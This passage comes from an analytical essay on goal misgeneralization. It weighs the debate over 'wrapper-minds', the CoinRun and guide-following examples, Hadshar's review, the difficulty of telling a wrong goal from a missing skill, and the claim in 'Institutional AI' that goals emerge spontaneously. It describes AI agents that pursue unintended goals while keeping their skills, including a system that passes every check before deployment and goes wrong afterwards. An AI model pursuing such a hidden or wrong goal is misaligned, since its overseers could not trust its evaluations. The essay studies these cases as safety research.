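The defender of wrapper-minds replies that this can't work in a sufficiently varied world. An agent has limited memory, so it can't store a heuristic for every situation it might meet, and it needs a generator to create new ones as it goes. The defender argues that training would aim this generator at whatever training rewards, and would give it control over the existing heuristics so that it could override any that stopped being useful.

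The critics accept that a capable agent would need a generator, but not that it would control the agent's behavior. A heuristic such as "in unfamiliar surroundings, work out how to get back to familiar ones" could use the generator, store the result and carry on as before. The critics also doubt that training would keep the generator aimed at the reward. Evolution gave people the ability to make plans for almost anything, but people don't use it mainly to have as many descendants as possible.

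The defender argues that training wouldn't build a generator unless it helped the agent earn reward, because heuristics that worked against the reward would waste effort and training should weaken them. This is a good reason to expect the generator to help the agent earn reward during training, but the agent could also use it for other things.

The defender and the critic also disagree about what varied training can achieve. The defender argues that each additional situation rules out some wrong goals, so the agent's goal should get closer to the intended one. The critic answers that the agent may learn what earns reward as a fact about the world without changing its goals. The CoinRun results favour the defender, since training on even a few levels with moved coins changed the agent's target. But the CoinRun agent was too simple to learn about its reward without changing how it acted.

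Both sides think that a sufficiently general agent would have some machinery that takes a subgoal and works out how to achieve it. This agreement matters more for separability than their disagreement does. If the machinery worked for goals the agent had never trained on, the agent would have general skill in the strongest sense, but its goals could still be a large collection of context-specific responses. An agent's skill might therefore be separable from its goals even if it had no single goal.

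Few of the agents in the table show signs of such machinery. The CoinRun agent applies one fixed rule to each picture, and its test levels contain only familiar kinds of obstacles. The language model that finds its way to any square named in its prompt is a better candidate, although it still picked up useless keys. One could test for the machinery directly by giving an agent an obstacle that none of its learned responses could handle, then repeating the test with a different target behind the obstacle. An agent with a working generator should get past the obstacle both times.

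### Telling a wrong goal from a missing skill

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found the evidence for goal misgeneralization weak and fairly speculative. The review drew on the research literature and interviews with six AI researchers, none of whom were sceptical of existential risk from AI. Hadshar found no examples of real-world harm, and all the examples of goal misgeneralization came from demonstrations rather than deployed systems. Some of the demonstrations involved very crude differences between training and test.

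Hadshar also argues that goal failures are often hard to distinguish from capability failures. One example in the review is a medical system that learned to treat a ruler in a picture of a tumour as a sign of malignancy, and no longer predicted malignancy well on more varied pictures. We can describe the system as finding rulers as competently as ever, or as lacking the skill to recognize malignant tumours. Neither description is wrong, and we can't choose between them by measuring accuracy on the new pictures.

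CoinRun is easier to describe as a goal failure because the agent still clears difficult obstacles while pursuing the wrong goal. A system that only sorts pictures has no comparable task, so it shows hardly any skill when its answers are wrong. Hadshar observes that systems whose wrong goal makes them incompetent at their job are unlikely to be deployed. It is more worrying when a system does well in every check before deployment and goes wrong only afterwards.

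Victoria Krakovna, a co-author of the paper by Shah and colleagues, had a similar doubt in one of the interviews for the review. She said of the existing examples that "we can't actually say that it has learned a goal" and that the system might only be following the wrong heuristic.

The review treats a network's inner workings as unobservable, but Mini and colleagues published their edits to the mouse's activations that same year. It also wrongly describes the cheese maze, a separate experiment, as a test of a CoinRun agent. Neither problem affects its main point, which is that a goal failure is hard to tell from a capability failure by behaviour alone.

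Hadshar also suggests that it may not matter whether a system actually has a wrong goal or only behaves as if it does, because a sufficiently capable system that behaves that way is misaligned in practice. This is reasonable for judging the harm a system is doing now, but the distinction still matters for predicting what it will do next. Heuristics may stop working together in the next unfamiliar setting, whereas an agent that plans towards a stored goal may find new ways to reach it.

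### How common the failure is

Shah and colleagues selected examples in which the model did well in training and badly in the new setting, kept capabilities that observers could clearly see, and behaved in a way that fitted some non-trivial goal. These conditions are sensible for demonstrating the phenomenon. But they exclude every case in which the capabilities also failed, so the examples can't show how often capabilities carry over to a new setting when the intended goal doesn't.

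The paper claims only that goal misgeneralization *can* occur. Three of its five examples were designed by hand, including the world of monsters and shields, which took some adjustment. In the other two, the guide-following agent and InstructGPT, the failure arose without being designed, but two examples are far too few to estimate how often it happens.

To estimate the frequency, researchers would have to choose a range of training environments and changes in advance, then report every outcome. The studies of yellow lines and coloured shapes come closest, because they tested large sets of agents on a fixed list of object pairs. These studies did not select for retained skill, and it was much less consistent than the famous examples suggest. Some yellow-line agents lost much of their skill when a line's colour changed, and Brown and Young's agents often reached neither object, although some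 of them may have lacked the goal rather than the skill.

### Are these cases evidence of emergent goals?

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) goes much further, calling goal misgeneralization studies the "most direct empirical evidence" that goals emerge spontaneously in AI systems. It says that in these studies capabilities generalize while goals do not, and cites this as support for its claim that capable models can acquire internal goals that persist through prompts and further training.

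The evidence doesn't support calling these goals "internal". Shah and colleagues don't require a model to have an internal goal for its behavior to count as goal misgeneralization. Pierucci and colleagues say that the studies formalize goal misgeneralization with the agents-and-devices method, but only Langosco and colleagues did so, and they didn't apply the method to trained agents. Researchers who have looked inside trained agents have found some parts that track targets, but no component that clearly stores a goal.

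"Spontaneously" is also misleading, because running to the end of the level, collecting shields and following the guide all helped the agents earn reward in training. Pierucci and colleagues write that the guide-following agent was trained to follow a red expert, which would make following part of the intended task. But according to Shah and colleagues, its reward came only from the spheres.

The evidence is mixed on whether unintended targets persist through further training. They did in Brown and Young's agents and in one of the always-A models, but another always-A model recovered almost completely, and brief retraining made a CoinRun agent turn back for coins.
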